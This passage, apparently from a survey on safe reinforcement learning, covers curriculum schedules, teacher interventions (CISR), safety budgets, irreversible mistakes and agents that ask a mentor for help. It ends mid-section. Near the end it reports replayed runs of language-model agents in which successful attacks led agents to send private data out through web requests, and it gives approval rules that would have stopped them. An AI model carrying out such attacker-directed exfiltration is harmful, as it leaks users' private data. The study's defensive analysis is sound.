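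| Model | No curriculum | VCRL | AdaRFT | VI-CuRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 15.2% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 37.2% | 40.2% | 43.0% |

VCRL did worse than no curriculum on three of the four models, and AdaRFT did worse on two. VI-CuRL is Cai and Sugiyama's own method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods. It starts with the prompts on which the model is most confident, measured by low entropy, and gradually adds the rest. This needs no answer checker, but the model can be confident in wrong answers.

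Evidence from pretraining suggests that the selection and order of training data can both help. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that a curriculum had used up to its best point and shuffled it. Models trained on the shuffled data beat a random baseline, and models trained on the ordered data did better still. But the main problem a reinforcement curriculum addresses is the absence of any successful answers, which doesn't arise in pretraining because the data always supplies a correct next word.

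Differences in starting ability may explain part of the conflict. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B already solved 39% of the hardest arithmetic problems in one of Mordig and colleagues' training sets. At that rate, 98% of groups of eight attempts include both successes and failures, so random order gives a strong signal from the start. Parashar and colleagues' Qwen model solved only 0.1% of hard Countdown problems, and at that rate fewer than 1% of groups would include both. But starting ability can't be the whole explanation, because on another arithmetic set Llama-3.2-1B solved only 4% to 10% of problems at the upper training levels before training, and order still made no clear difference. Random sampling included easier problems there too, and the model could apply what it learned from them to the harder ones.

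### Keeping easy tasks in the mix

A strict curriculum drops each difficulty level when the next one begins, so the agent can forget the easy tasks. Mixing all levels throughout training avoids this but leaves less time for the hard ones. Parashar and colleagues compared these schedules on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using four levels from trivial to hard.

| Schedule | Trivial Blocksworld | Hard Blocksworld | Trivial Countdown | Hard Countdown |
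|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixing | 98.0% | 26.3% | 96.1% | 18.1% |
| Strict stages | 46.0% | 5.8% | 57.7% | 31.5% |
| Gradual shift, broad mix | 98.0% | 32.9% | 98.9% | 18.9% |
| Gradual shift, narrower mix | 100% | 10.5% | 97.9% | 41.0% |

The model scored much lower on trivial tasks after training in strict stages than after equal mixing. These are final scores only, so the model may have lost the skill or never fully learned it. On Countdown, equal mixing gave a lower score on hard tasks than strict stages did. On Blocksworld, it gave higher scores on both trivial and hard tasks, so preserving performance on easy tasks doesn't always mean doing worse on hard ones.

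The gradual schedules draw each level k, numbered from 0 to 3, with a probability proportional to

exp[−(x − k)² / (2σ²)]

where x moves from 0 to 3 during training and σ sets how widely the schedule mixes levels. In the narrower version, σ is 0.5, and trivial tasks make up 88% of the data at the start but less than 1% after a quarter of the run. The model still solved 97.9% of trivial Countdown problems at the end. Continued practice on neighbouring levels may have preserved the skill, so an agent doesn't always need to keep practising the easiest tasks themselves. But the schedule that did best on hard Countdown did worse than equal mixing on hard Blocksworld, so a designer can't assume that one setting will suit a new task.

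*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes a cumulative curriculum, which adds each new level without removing the old ones. The earlier levels can then take up much of the training time. With four equally long stages and equal sampling from all available levels, trivial tasks take up 52% of the run and hard ones 6%. With strict stages, where each stage uses only one level, each level gets 25%.

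Reserving a small share of each batch for old tasks takes less compute. In a batch of 1,024 problems, a 5% share for easy tasks is about 51 problems. While the model succeeds on 98% of its attempts, only about 8 of the 51 problems have both successes and failures, so most of them produce no update. If the success rate falls to 90%, about 29 do, so the training signal from these tasks grows as the model begins to forget them.

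## Introducing danger in stages

A curriculum over danger can keep the task the same and gradually reduce the learner's protection, whereas a curriculum over difficulty changes the task, for instance by making a maze larger. On the cliff grid, a designer could begin by returning the agent to its previous square whenever it steps over the edge. Later, the same mistake would send the agent back to the start, and only in the last stage would the cliff be unguarded.

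Easy tasks can be unsafe. A goal just behind a hazard may be easier to reach than one at the end of a long detour, so a curriculum based only on difficulty can lead an agent into danger.

### A teacher with a set of rescues

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called CISR and compares it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The child starts with training wheels, then rides with an adult who is ready to catch them but doesn't need to know how to ride, and then rides with knee and elbow guards.

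In CISR, the learning agent is the student, and a program called the teacher has a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention has a set of trigger states and a rule for where the teacher moves the student. When the student enters a trigger state, its next action has no effect and earns no reward, and the teacher moves it to a safe state. The teacher does not need the student's reward function or a policy for the task, but whoever designs the interventions must know roughly how the environment behaves near the danger.

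The teacher's help ends with training, so the student has to learn to do without it. Turchetta and colleagues therefore count rescues as a cost in a constrained MDP. Under intervention i, the student

maximises E[total reward], subject to E[visits to unsafe states] ≤ κᵢ and E[visits to trigger states] ≤ τᵢ

where both averages are per episode and the teacher sets the limits κᵢ and τᵢ. The student learns with a Lagrangian method, so the penalty for a rescue grows while the student needs too many of them.

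Before each possible switch, the teacher tests the student under the current intervention. It moves to the next one when

average return ≥ ω₁ and average rescues − τᵢ ≤ ω₂

The thresholds ω₁ and ω₂ apply to simple averages, without a statistical test of whether the student is ready. A curriculum with two switches requires seven choices: three interventions and two pairs of thresholds. The teacher makes these choices by trial and error on practice students. It trains each student with one curriculum, records the student's final performance, and chooses the next student's curriculum using Bayesian optimisation, a search method for trials that take a lot of time or computation.

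### Safety during and after training

Turchetta and colleagues prove one proposition about safety during training and another about safety afterwards.

The student can never reach an unsafe state during training if every unsafe state is a trigger state and no single action can lead from outside the trigger states into an unsafe one. The trigger states then form a buffer that the student can't cross in one step, whatever policy it follows. If wind can push a drone up to two metres between decisions, a one-metre buffer around a wall is too thin, because the drone could hit the wall from outside the buffer before the teacher intervenes.

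For safety after training, let κ be the highest failure rate that the designer accepts without the teacher. If

τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ

then any policy that meets the limits under intervention i also meets the limit without it. The proof relies on the fact that the protected and unprotected environments are identical until the first rescue. Suppose the student needs a rescue in at most 4% of episodes and comes to harm despite the teacher in at most 1%. Without the teacher, every failure has to come from one of these two groups, so at most 5% of episodes can fail.

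This guarantee covers only students that meet the limits by the end of training, and it assumes that the environment stays the same. It is also pessimistic because it counts every visit to a trigger state as a failure, even though an unprotected student might escape from some of them.

### Results in two simulated tasks

In the simulated task Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground. The student can't sense its height above the ground, so it can land safely only on the pad. Both interventions use a funnel above the pad, which is steep in the Narrow intervention and much broader in the Wide one. If the student leaves the funnel, or comes down on the pad too fast or too tilted, the teacher stops it and moves it to a safe position. The optimised curriculum starts with Narrow and switches to Wide.

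| Protection in training | Successful landings afterwards | Failed landings afterwards | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| None | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

The figures are averages over ten students for each kind of protection. The optimised curriculum reduced training failures by a factor of almost 800. The small difference in success between the curriculum and unprotected training may be chance, since the order reversed when the researchers repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds (89.2% with the curriculum and 88.5% without protection). A few failures remained, so the interventions didn't fully meet the conditions for safety during training.

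Training with CISR's protection was far safer than using the finished policy without it. The finished policy fails in 10.5% of unprotected landings, so a student has about as many failures in 15 of those landings as in its entire training. CISR can greatly reduce failures during training and still produce a policy that is too unsafe to use.

The other task, Frozen Lake, is a 10 × 10 grid with many lakes. The student moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Two soft resets trigger at different distances from a lake and put the student back where it was one step earlier. A hard reset sends it back to the start.

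Students trained with only a soft reset reached the goal in 83% to 85% of episodes once the teacher was gone. During training, the teacher had put them back on their route after every slip. Without the teacher, a slip left them beside a lake, where another could end the episode. Students trained with only the hard reset never reached the goal, because the teacher kept sending them back before they found it. The optimised curriculum began with a soft reset to let students discover the goal, then switched to the hard reset, which penalised mistakes. These students succeeded in 96% of episodes. Unprotected students succeeded in 77% and had about 3,076 failures each during training, while protected students had none.

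### The cost of practice students

The failure counts exclude the students the teacher practised on. In Frozen Lake, the teacher trained 30 students before the researchers evaluated its curriculum. In Lunar Lander, where results vary more between students, it tried 14 curricula on ten students each, or 140 in total. The teacher scored each student by running its finished policy without protection.

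In a simulator this takes only computing time, but with a real spacecraft it could mean many crashes. With one to three failures per student, as with the fixed interventions, 140 practice students would have roughly 140 to 480 failures during training. If the teacher then tested each one on 100 unprotected landings, and all were as good as the final students, it would add about 1,470 crashes. That is more than a single student has when training without protection, so the practice would prevent more failures than it caused only if the teacher went on to train at least two more students. With ten test landings each, one more student would be enough.

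The framework also lets the teacher test students under protection, with a heavy penalty if they need a rescue. This avoids the crashes but underrates students that can safely pass close to danger.

Developers could instead let the teacher practise in a simulator and use its curriculum on real machines. Turchetta and colleagues partly tested this idea by applying the Lunar Lander curriculum to students with noisy sensors and to students with a smaller network. In both cases, the success rate was within about one percentage point of that from unprotected training, with two or three training failures per student instead of more than 1,300. But both tests used the same simulator, so they don't show that a curriculum would carry over to a real machine. The curricula in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (Toonen and Simão, 2025) avoid the problem because they need no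 practice students. The designer either fixes the sequence of environments in advance or adapts it to the agent's own performance.

### Changing the safety budget

A designer can also vary how much unsafe behaviour the agent is allowed. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues call this limit the safety budget in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022). Their method, Simmer, starts with a small budget and gradually increases it. They had observed that agents with smaller budgets usually had smaller bursts of unsafe behaviour early in training.

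Simmer also adds the remaining budget to what the agent observes. Without discounting, the remaining budget starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. Suppose a robot may spend ten steps in a hazardous area and two routes cross halfway. If the robot has used eight of those steps when it reaches the crossing, it should take the safer way on, but if it has used two, it can take the shorter one. An agent that observes only its position can't tell these cases apart.

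The budget can follow a fixed schedule or respond to the agent's behaviour. In one version, after each round k of training, the algorithm compares the planned budget with the measured cost and sets

eₖ = planned budget − measured cost
dₖ₊₁ = dₖ + clip(K_p eₖ + K_i Σ e, −δ, δ)

Here Σ e is the sum of recent errors, K_p and K_i set how strongly the budget reacts, and δ is the largest change allowed in one round. If the plan allows a cost of 15 and the agent incurs 21, the error is −6, which pushes the next budget down. Small overruns that persist add up in the sum and also push the budget down. Another version uses Q-learning to decide whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. In a pendulum swing-up task, both versions reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, although an initial burst of violations remained.

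Sootla and colleagues then tested a fixed schedule on six simulated robot tasks, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The Simmer agent's cost per step over the whole of training was 22% to 30% lower than that of an agent with a budget of 25 throughout. The tighter limits alone would produce about this reduction, since four equally long stages at 10, 15, 20 and 25 average 17.5, which is 30% below 25. More informatively, the Simmer agent lost little reward, with a final return 13% lower in one task and within 1.3 points of the other agent's in the remaining five. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, because only the Simmer agent could observe its remaining budget.

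Learning a series of policies for different budgets takes more data, and the method does not guarantee safety. Sootla and colleagues consider the initial burst unavoidable unless the designer makes further assumptions about the environment.

Other recent methods make the limits stricter over time. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, gradually tighten constraints until they match those the agent will face in use. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) first rewards simulated drivers for making progress, then raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. *PACT* (2026), which trains robots to handle objects, warns that imposing all constraints at once can push a policy into unfamiliar situations where it loses its skill. It therefore strengthens the constraints in steps and uses a KL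 penalty to keep each new policy close to the last.

Whether to start with a strict or a loose budget depends on where the agent makes its mistakes. If early violations do real damage, a strict budget at the start limits them. Violations in a simulator do no damage, and an agent that faces strict limits too early may never learn the task, like the cautious agents that took neither route through the guarded maze.

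### Choosing tasks that avoid hazards

If nobody can rescue the agent, the designer can still choose tasks that keep it away from danger. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to show how an ordinary curriculum can instead lead the agent into danger. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach goals along the top, with a hazardous area in between. An existing method, CURROT, starts with nearby goals and moves them towards the final ones as the agent improves. Because it does not account for cost, it places many of the intermediate goals inside the hazard.

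Their own method, safe curriculum generation (SCG), has three phases. It first favours tasks where the agent incurs little cost, then tasks where the agent earns a high reward, and finally moves towards the target tasks while requiring both low cost and high reward. In the maze, most of SCG's goals moved up a safe corridor on the right.

The researchers measured safety during training by adding up the cost above the limit:

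regret = Σ max(0, average cost in the episode − limit)

Across the maze and two simulated robot tasks, SCG had the lowest regret of the methods that reached zero final cost and the highest success rate. Some other methods had less regret in the maze but did not learn the task reliably. When the researchers left out the safety phase in a task where a robot pushes a box, several of the finished policies were unsafe. Early safe practice therefore seems to affect the final policy as well as the damage during training, though this test had only five runs per version. SCG doesn't override the agent's actions and can't guarantee safety. If the first tasks are already dangerous, it may take several rounds to find safe ones.

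### What a protected learner misses

A protected agent may never experience what it will later have to avoid. In CISR, the student's actions have no effect in trigger states, so it can't learn to get out of danger by itself. It may also learn to rely on the teacher, as the students with soft resets did in Frozen Lake. And it may see too little of the environment, which would explain why 30% of landings failed after training in the narrow funnel.

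An agent that learns to avoid failures can still lack experience of disturbances. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts a hazard analysis method from engineering, examined an agent that had to avoid obstacles in wind. It judged the agent safe only in conditions close to those in training, with obstacles of constant size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. The remedy was to add a training stage of 3 million steps for each wind level.

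One reply is that the student doesn't need to experience the harm as long as it is penalized for each rescue. If it learns to stay out of the trigger states, it can't reach the danger behind them. This works only if the penalty is high enough. In Frozen Lake, the penalty was at most 0.5 points per rescue, while reaching the goal earned 6, so a student could accept several rescues on the way to the goal. The hard reset was a stronger deterrent because it also made the student start again. But a student that avoids every trigger state doesn't practice recovering from one, which it may need to do if a gust of wind later pushes it there.

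The agent can get that practice in a simulator, where it can fail without doing damage. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), who all work for the robots' maker, ANYbotics, send simulated four-legged robots to places where they expect trouble. They begin with an ordinary terrain curriculum and start sending the robots to dangerous places only once the curriculum has reached its hardest level.

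A network then predicts the robot's future safety cost from each state. The cost covers tilting too far, folding the legs too close to the body, and hitting something with the thigh or lower leg. The network predicts 32 possible costs, from low to high, and the curriculum uses the average of the two highest to decide which terrains and random disturbances the robot practises more often. The 10% of states with the highest predicted risk had 6.9 times the average rate of serious collisions within the next two seconds.

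In simulation, the improvement was small. On a test weighted towards difficult terrain, 4.8% of episodes failed, compared with 6.2% for a curriculum based on learning progress. This difference was similar to the variation between training runs. It was clearer on real robots, which crossed a 25-centimetre step 300 times with each method.

| Training method | Crossings with a lower-leg collision, per 100 | Foot scuffs, per 100 |
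|---|---|---|
| Ordinary terrain curriculum | 25.7 | 31.0 |
| Learning progress | 29.0 | 14.3 |
| Predicted danger | 10.7 | 29.0 |

Foot scuffs, which the safety cost didn't include, were twice as frequent as with the learning-progress curriculum. The robot learned to avoid the contacts the designers had listed, but may have replaced some of them with unlisted ones. In a separate test on stairs, lower-leg collisions occurred in 33 of 50 trials with the ordinary curriculum and in none with the new one, and scuffs fell from 14 to 7.

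Simulated failures help only with dangers that the simulator includes. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates new scenarios in an order meant to strengthen a probabilistic safety guarantee, which reduces the need to list scenarios by hand. The generated scenarios still depend on how well the simulator reproduces the real environment.

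The designer can also withdraw protection gradually, so that the agent gets more control as it becomes safer. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) does this for lane changes on a highway. A teacher trained in one traffic environment supervises a student in another, overriding it often at first and less as its driving improves. Cao, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue that strict interventions cause abrupt changes that disrupt learning. Their agent shifts smoothly towards safer behaviour as the risk rises. They tested it in simulation and on a physical cart-pole. Because this protection is part of the policy, the agent can keep it after training.

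Removing the teacher entirely can bring back forgetting. If the student continues to learn after the rescues stop, its only new examples of the danger come from real accidents. This may be one reason why the Pong agents that Saunders and colleagues trained still caused occasional catastrophes after the human overseer stopped blocking dangerous actions.

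## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

During training, a teacher or a simulator can make most mistakes reversible. An agent with neither may have to choose between actions nobody has tried, and a wrong choice can be permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest case the Heaven or Hell problem. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever, and the other leads to a trap, where reward is low and no later action leads out. The agent has no information about which is which.

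### Why an agent can't solve this alone

Theorists measure a learner by its regret, which here means the best policy's total reward minus the learner's. A learner succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two small environments to show why an agent can't guarantee low regret when one of its actions may be a trap. In the first environment, action *a* earns 1 point per step and action *b* leads to a state that pays nothing forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. If the agent starts with action *a* with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is at least (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. Whatever p is, one of these is at least T/2, which is an average loss of at least 500,000 points over a million steps. More experience doesn't help, because the agent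 has to try an action to learn which one is safe, and it can't recover if it chooses the wrong one.

Standard regret bounds avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable. Some assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others return the agent to the start after each episode, which is realistic in a simulator but not after a car crash. Still others avoid the problem less obviously, by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent caught in a trap performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees over a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

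Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that eventually act as well as possible from their current position in any environment that a computer could simulate. They prove that, if such an agent can never settle into near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can't destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

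In the proof, the agent has to keep trying everything because an untried course of action might always lead to more reward. Even a small risk of destruction in each trial makes destruction nearly certain if the trials continue. The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens, and it covers only agents that meet a very demanding standard. An ordinary ε-greedy agent generally doesn't meet that standard, because it may not explore enough to find rare events.

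### Keeping a way back

An agent with some knowledge of its surroundings can limit itself to places it can return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the designer choose a safety level δ and allow an exploring policy only if

P(the agent gets home from wherever it is when recalled) ≥ δ

The recall can come at any time, and the probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the environment. With δ = 0.98, a helicopter learning to fly must have a 98% chance of landing safely whenever its operator ends the experiment.

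The agent also needs to know which way leads back. Suppose it has two equally likely maps, and the only way home is up on one map and left on the other. If a wrong turn is fatal, the agent has only a 50% chance of getting home, even though both maps show a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works across the possible environments. Deciding whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check, so it sometimes rejects safe routes.

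They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. An explorer without a safety condition soon got stuck in a crater. The rover gathered 2.4 times as much information about the terrain with δ at 0.98, and 11 times as much with δ at 0.7. The safety condition helped exploration here because a stuck rover stops learning, but the strictest setting, δ at 1, allowed no exploration.

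An exploring robot needs to check both that the ground ahead is safe and that it can return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compares several exploration rules for a rover on simulated Martian terrain. A rover that checked only for safe ground soon reached a place with no safe path onwards. A rule that considered only whether the rover could return treated every place as reachable, including unsafe ones. The full method checked both and explored more than 80% of the ground it could safely reach.

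These methods need a model of where actions lead. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) instead train a second policy to undo what the first one does. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then returns the robot to its starting position. Before each forward action, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimate of its own success, and allows the action only if

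Q_reset(s, a) ≥ Q_min

If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failed one, then without discounting Q_reset is the probability that a reset succeeds. With Q_min at 0.4, the reset policy takes over whenever that probability falls below 40%. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, so the forward policy can explore further. If the reset policy fails several times in a row, a person has to reset the robot.

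In a small grid, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. With a simulated runner that could fall off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many manual resets as ordinary training and ended with a much higher reward.

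The reset policy can't detect that a state is dangerous until the agent has visited it or a similar one, so some early mistakes are unavoidable. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation.

### Which software actions can be undone

Designers of software agents can record in advance what it would take to undo an action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for this and applies them to 536 tools that language-model agents can use, such as commands for files, databases and browsers.

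| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| R1 | Restoring a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
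| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

A tool's class can depend on how the agent uses it. An unknown tool counts as R4 unless a trusted source describes it. Sending a message to an outsider is R4 even if the agent can delete the message, because the recipient may already have read it.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show that an undo command can fail or do new damage. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased any work a colleague had done since. A more careful method merged the versions and kept the colleague's changes, but stopped when the agent and the colleague had edited the same line. In Git, which tracks versions of files, the documented way to undo a commit normally worked, but when the agent had committed during an unfinished merge, it restored the files and lost the record of the merge.

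The class labels are still drafts. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed 148 of them with AI suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels. Of the other 73, 67 were higher. The review wasn't independent, so it doesn't establish which labels are right, but it shows that reversibility is hard to judge even with the tool's description at hand.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

An agent can also avoid trying unknown actions by asking a mentor who knows what to do. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one question is enough. But a mentor can't answer a question at every step forever, and the agent should eventually manage without help.

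Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is possible. Let μₜ be the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at step t. The chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of these values. The researchers define regret as

(product of μₜ for the mentor's actions) − (product of μₜ for the agent's actions)

They want this difference to approach zero in longer runs, while questions take up a shrinking share of the steps. They prove that, in general, no algorithm can achieve both. If questions become rare, then in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

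The proof divides situations into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. It gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 steps. Even if the average risk of disaster from a wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

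The construction requires a mentor whose behaviour is arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples. One such rule is "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance". For some families, they also need to limit how precisely an adversary can choose the situations the agent meets.

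### Act if familiar, otherwise ask

They also assume that advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

The left side is the change in safety when the agent uses advice from x′ in situation x. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, old advice adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk. The 2025 paper gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer.

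The algorithm gives a weight to each candidate rule for the mentor's behaviour. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of the rules that would have chosen differently. At each step, it uses the weights to propose an action. If the mentor has chosen that action in a recorded situation within a distance ε of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.

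The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm of each one. In the 2025 version, the total extra risk compared with the mentor is at most

L · ε · (expected number of mistakes)

If n numbers describe a situation, the researchers set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) for a run of T steps. The number of mistakes then grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). The total extra risk is ε times this number, so it shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The share of steps on which the agent asks for help shrinks at the same rate, so both approach zero as runs get longer.

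The 2025 paper extends this guarantee to reward. It starts the agent and the mentor from the same point and compares their rewards in the states their own actions lead to, so an agent in Hell earns less than a mentor in Heaven on every later step. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per step also approaches zero, even with infinitely many possible states and no resets. They say they know of no earlier proof of this kind.

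### How the guarantee weakens with more dimensions

The guarantee becomes very weak when a situation takes many numbers to describe. The table uses only the main term of the bound, T^(−1/(2n+2)), and leaves out constants and slower-growing factors.

| Numbers describing the situation (n) | Share of steps with questions, in a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
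| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The agent needs recorded advice for situations close to every one it may meet. At a spacing of 0.1, covering a line of length 1 takes about 10 examples, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about 10 billion. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a bound that grows with this count is useless for raw images.

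A bound describes the worst case, so an agent whose experience stays within a few familiar kinds of situation could ask for help far less often. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions. Both remain possibilities, since the papers are theoretical and the researchers say in the later one that their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

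### What other guarantees assume

Kosoy's agent, which doesn't need to measure similarity, starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, and drops those that become too improbable. It takes an action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor might take that action too. Otherwise it lets the mentor act. Since the mentor never enters a trap, any action the mentor might take is safe.

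The mentor must also have some minimum chance of taking the best action in each state, but it can otherwise be quite poor. If every action is safe, a mentor that chooses at random meets this requirement, and the agent can still learn the best policy. Plaut and colleagues compare their agent only with its mentor, so their guarantee doesn't cover outperforming the mentor.

Kosoy's guarantee requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true. Adding hypotheses makes it more likely that one is true, but quickly weakens the guarantee, because the bound on regret contains a factor of about N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and constants left out, the bound is uninformative until the agent plans over about a trillion steps.

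*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also combines a mentor with Bayesian inference, in which the agent updates the probabilities of its hypotheses as it learns. According to Plaut and colleagues, Bayesian methods of this kind need a starting set of hypotheses that contains the truth or something close to it, and are often impractical to compute. They add that Cohen and Hutter's work focuses on safety, and that any guarantee about reward compares policies from the agent's current position. Such a guarantee wouldn't include the reward lost by falling into a trap earlier.

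Mentee, the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose, explores only by letting a mentor act. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control approaches zero. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both its weak mentor and existing agents designed to explore everything.

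### Can agents recognise unfamiliar situations?

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the agent measures distances between situations perfectly. They compare this to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, which they call a major open problem.

A small error rate can break both parts of the guarantee. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 unfamiliar situations, its detector misses 1% of them, and each missed situation has a 5% chance of leading the agent into a trap. The agent has a 39% chance of entering at least one trap. If the detector also flags 2% of familiar situations by mistake, the agent will keep asking for help in about 2% of steps however long it trains.

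Neural networks have no built-in signal that an input is new. A common substitute is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of inexperience, as ORAC also does. Eysenbach and colleagues used 20 value networks to decide when to hand control to the reset policy. In the puck task, an agent with a single network failed to learn and still needed many manual resets, while adding networks to a group slightly reduced the resets. This suggests that several networks evaluate new states better than one, but the experiment measured rewards and manual resets, not how many unfamiliar states the networks missed.

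In the race-car and pendulum experiments described earlier, considering several plausible models also kept costs lower than relying on one average model. However, networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. A lower threshold for disagreement would catch more new situations but also stop more useful exploration. In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid, the agents quicker to hand over control failed to solve the task when Q_min was too high.

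A program can easily check whether a language-model agent's tool is on a list, but noticing that a familiar tool has become dangerous in new circumstances is much harder. In the Git experiment, the same kind of commit was reversible in one case but only partly reversible in another, because a merge was pending. An agent that compared only the commands would treat the two cases alike and apply the wrong advice. Local generalization could still hold if the description included the pending merge, but someone would have to know that the merge mattered.

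Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, they could identify the action responsible. A rule requiring approval before any action that changes something would have stopped 18 of these actions. Waghmare and Sufi's own rule also depends on what the agent did earlier. Once the agent has read data, any action that could send data out needs approval unless the destination is on an approved list. This rule would have stopped all 29.

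The 11 additional actions were all web requests, which seem only to read data but can also send private data to an outside server. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the new rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. However, people wrote the new rule because they already knew about this danger. The experiment didn't test whether a language model could recognise a danger that nobody had listed, or what the agents would have done after someone stopped them.

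Even with a perfect detector, the agent still depends on its mentor. A car approaching an obstacle may have no time to wait for an answer, and the mentor's time is expensive, as the Pong experiments showed. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees also compare the agent with the mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is unsafe. The 2024 paper suggests that it may be better not to use the agent for a task if no mentor can do it safely almost every time.

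## How much evidence to require before live trials

Developers who decide against using an agent can reconsider later. Before allowing live trials, in which mistakes have real consequences, they can collect evidence from a simulator or from the records of an existing system. Waiting costs money and postpones any benefits from the agent, so at some point more evidence is no longer worth the delay.

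### When waiting is worth its cost

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the decision. A company plans N live trials of a warehouse robot. Each trial fails with probability p if the company starts now, and with a lower probability q if it first spends another month on simulation. Each failure does damage D, and a month's delay costs C. The company should wait if

N (p − q) D > C

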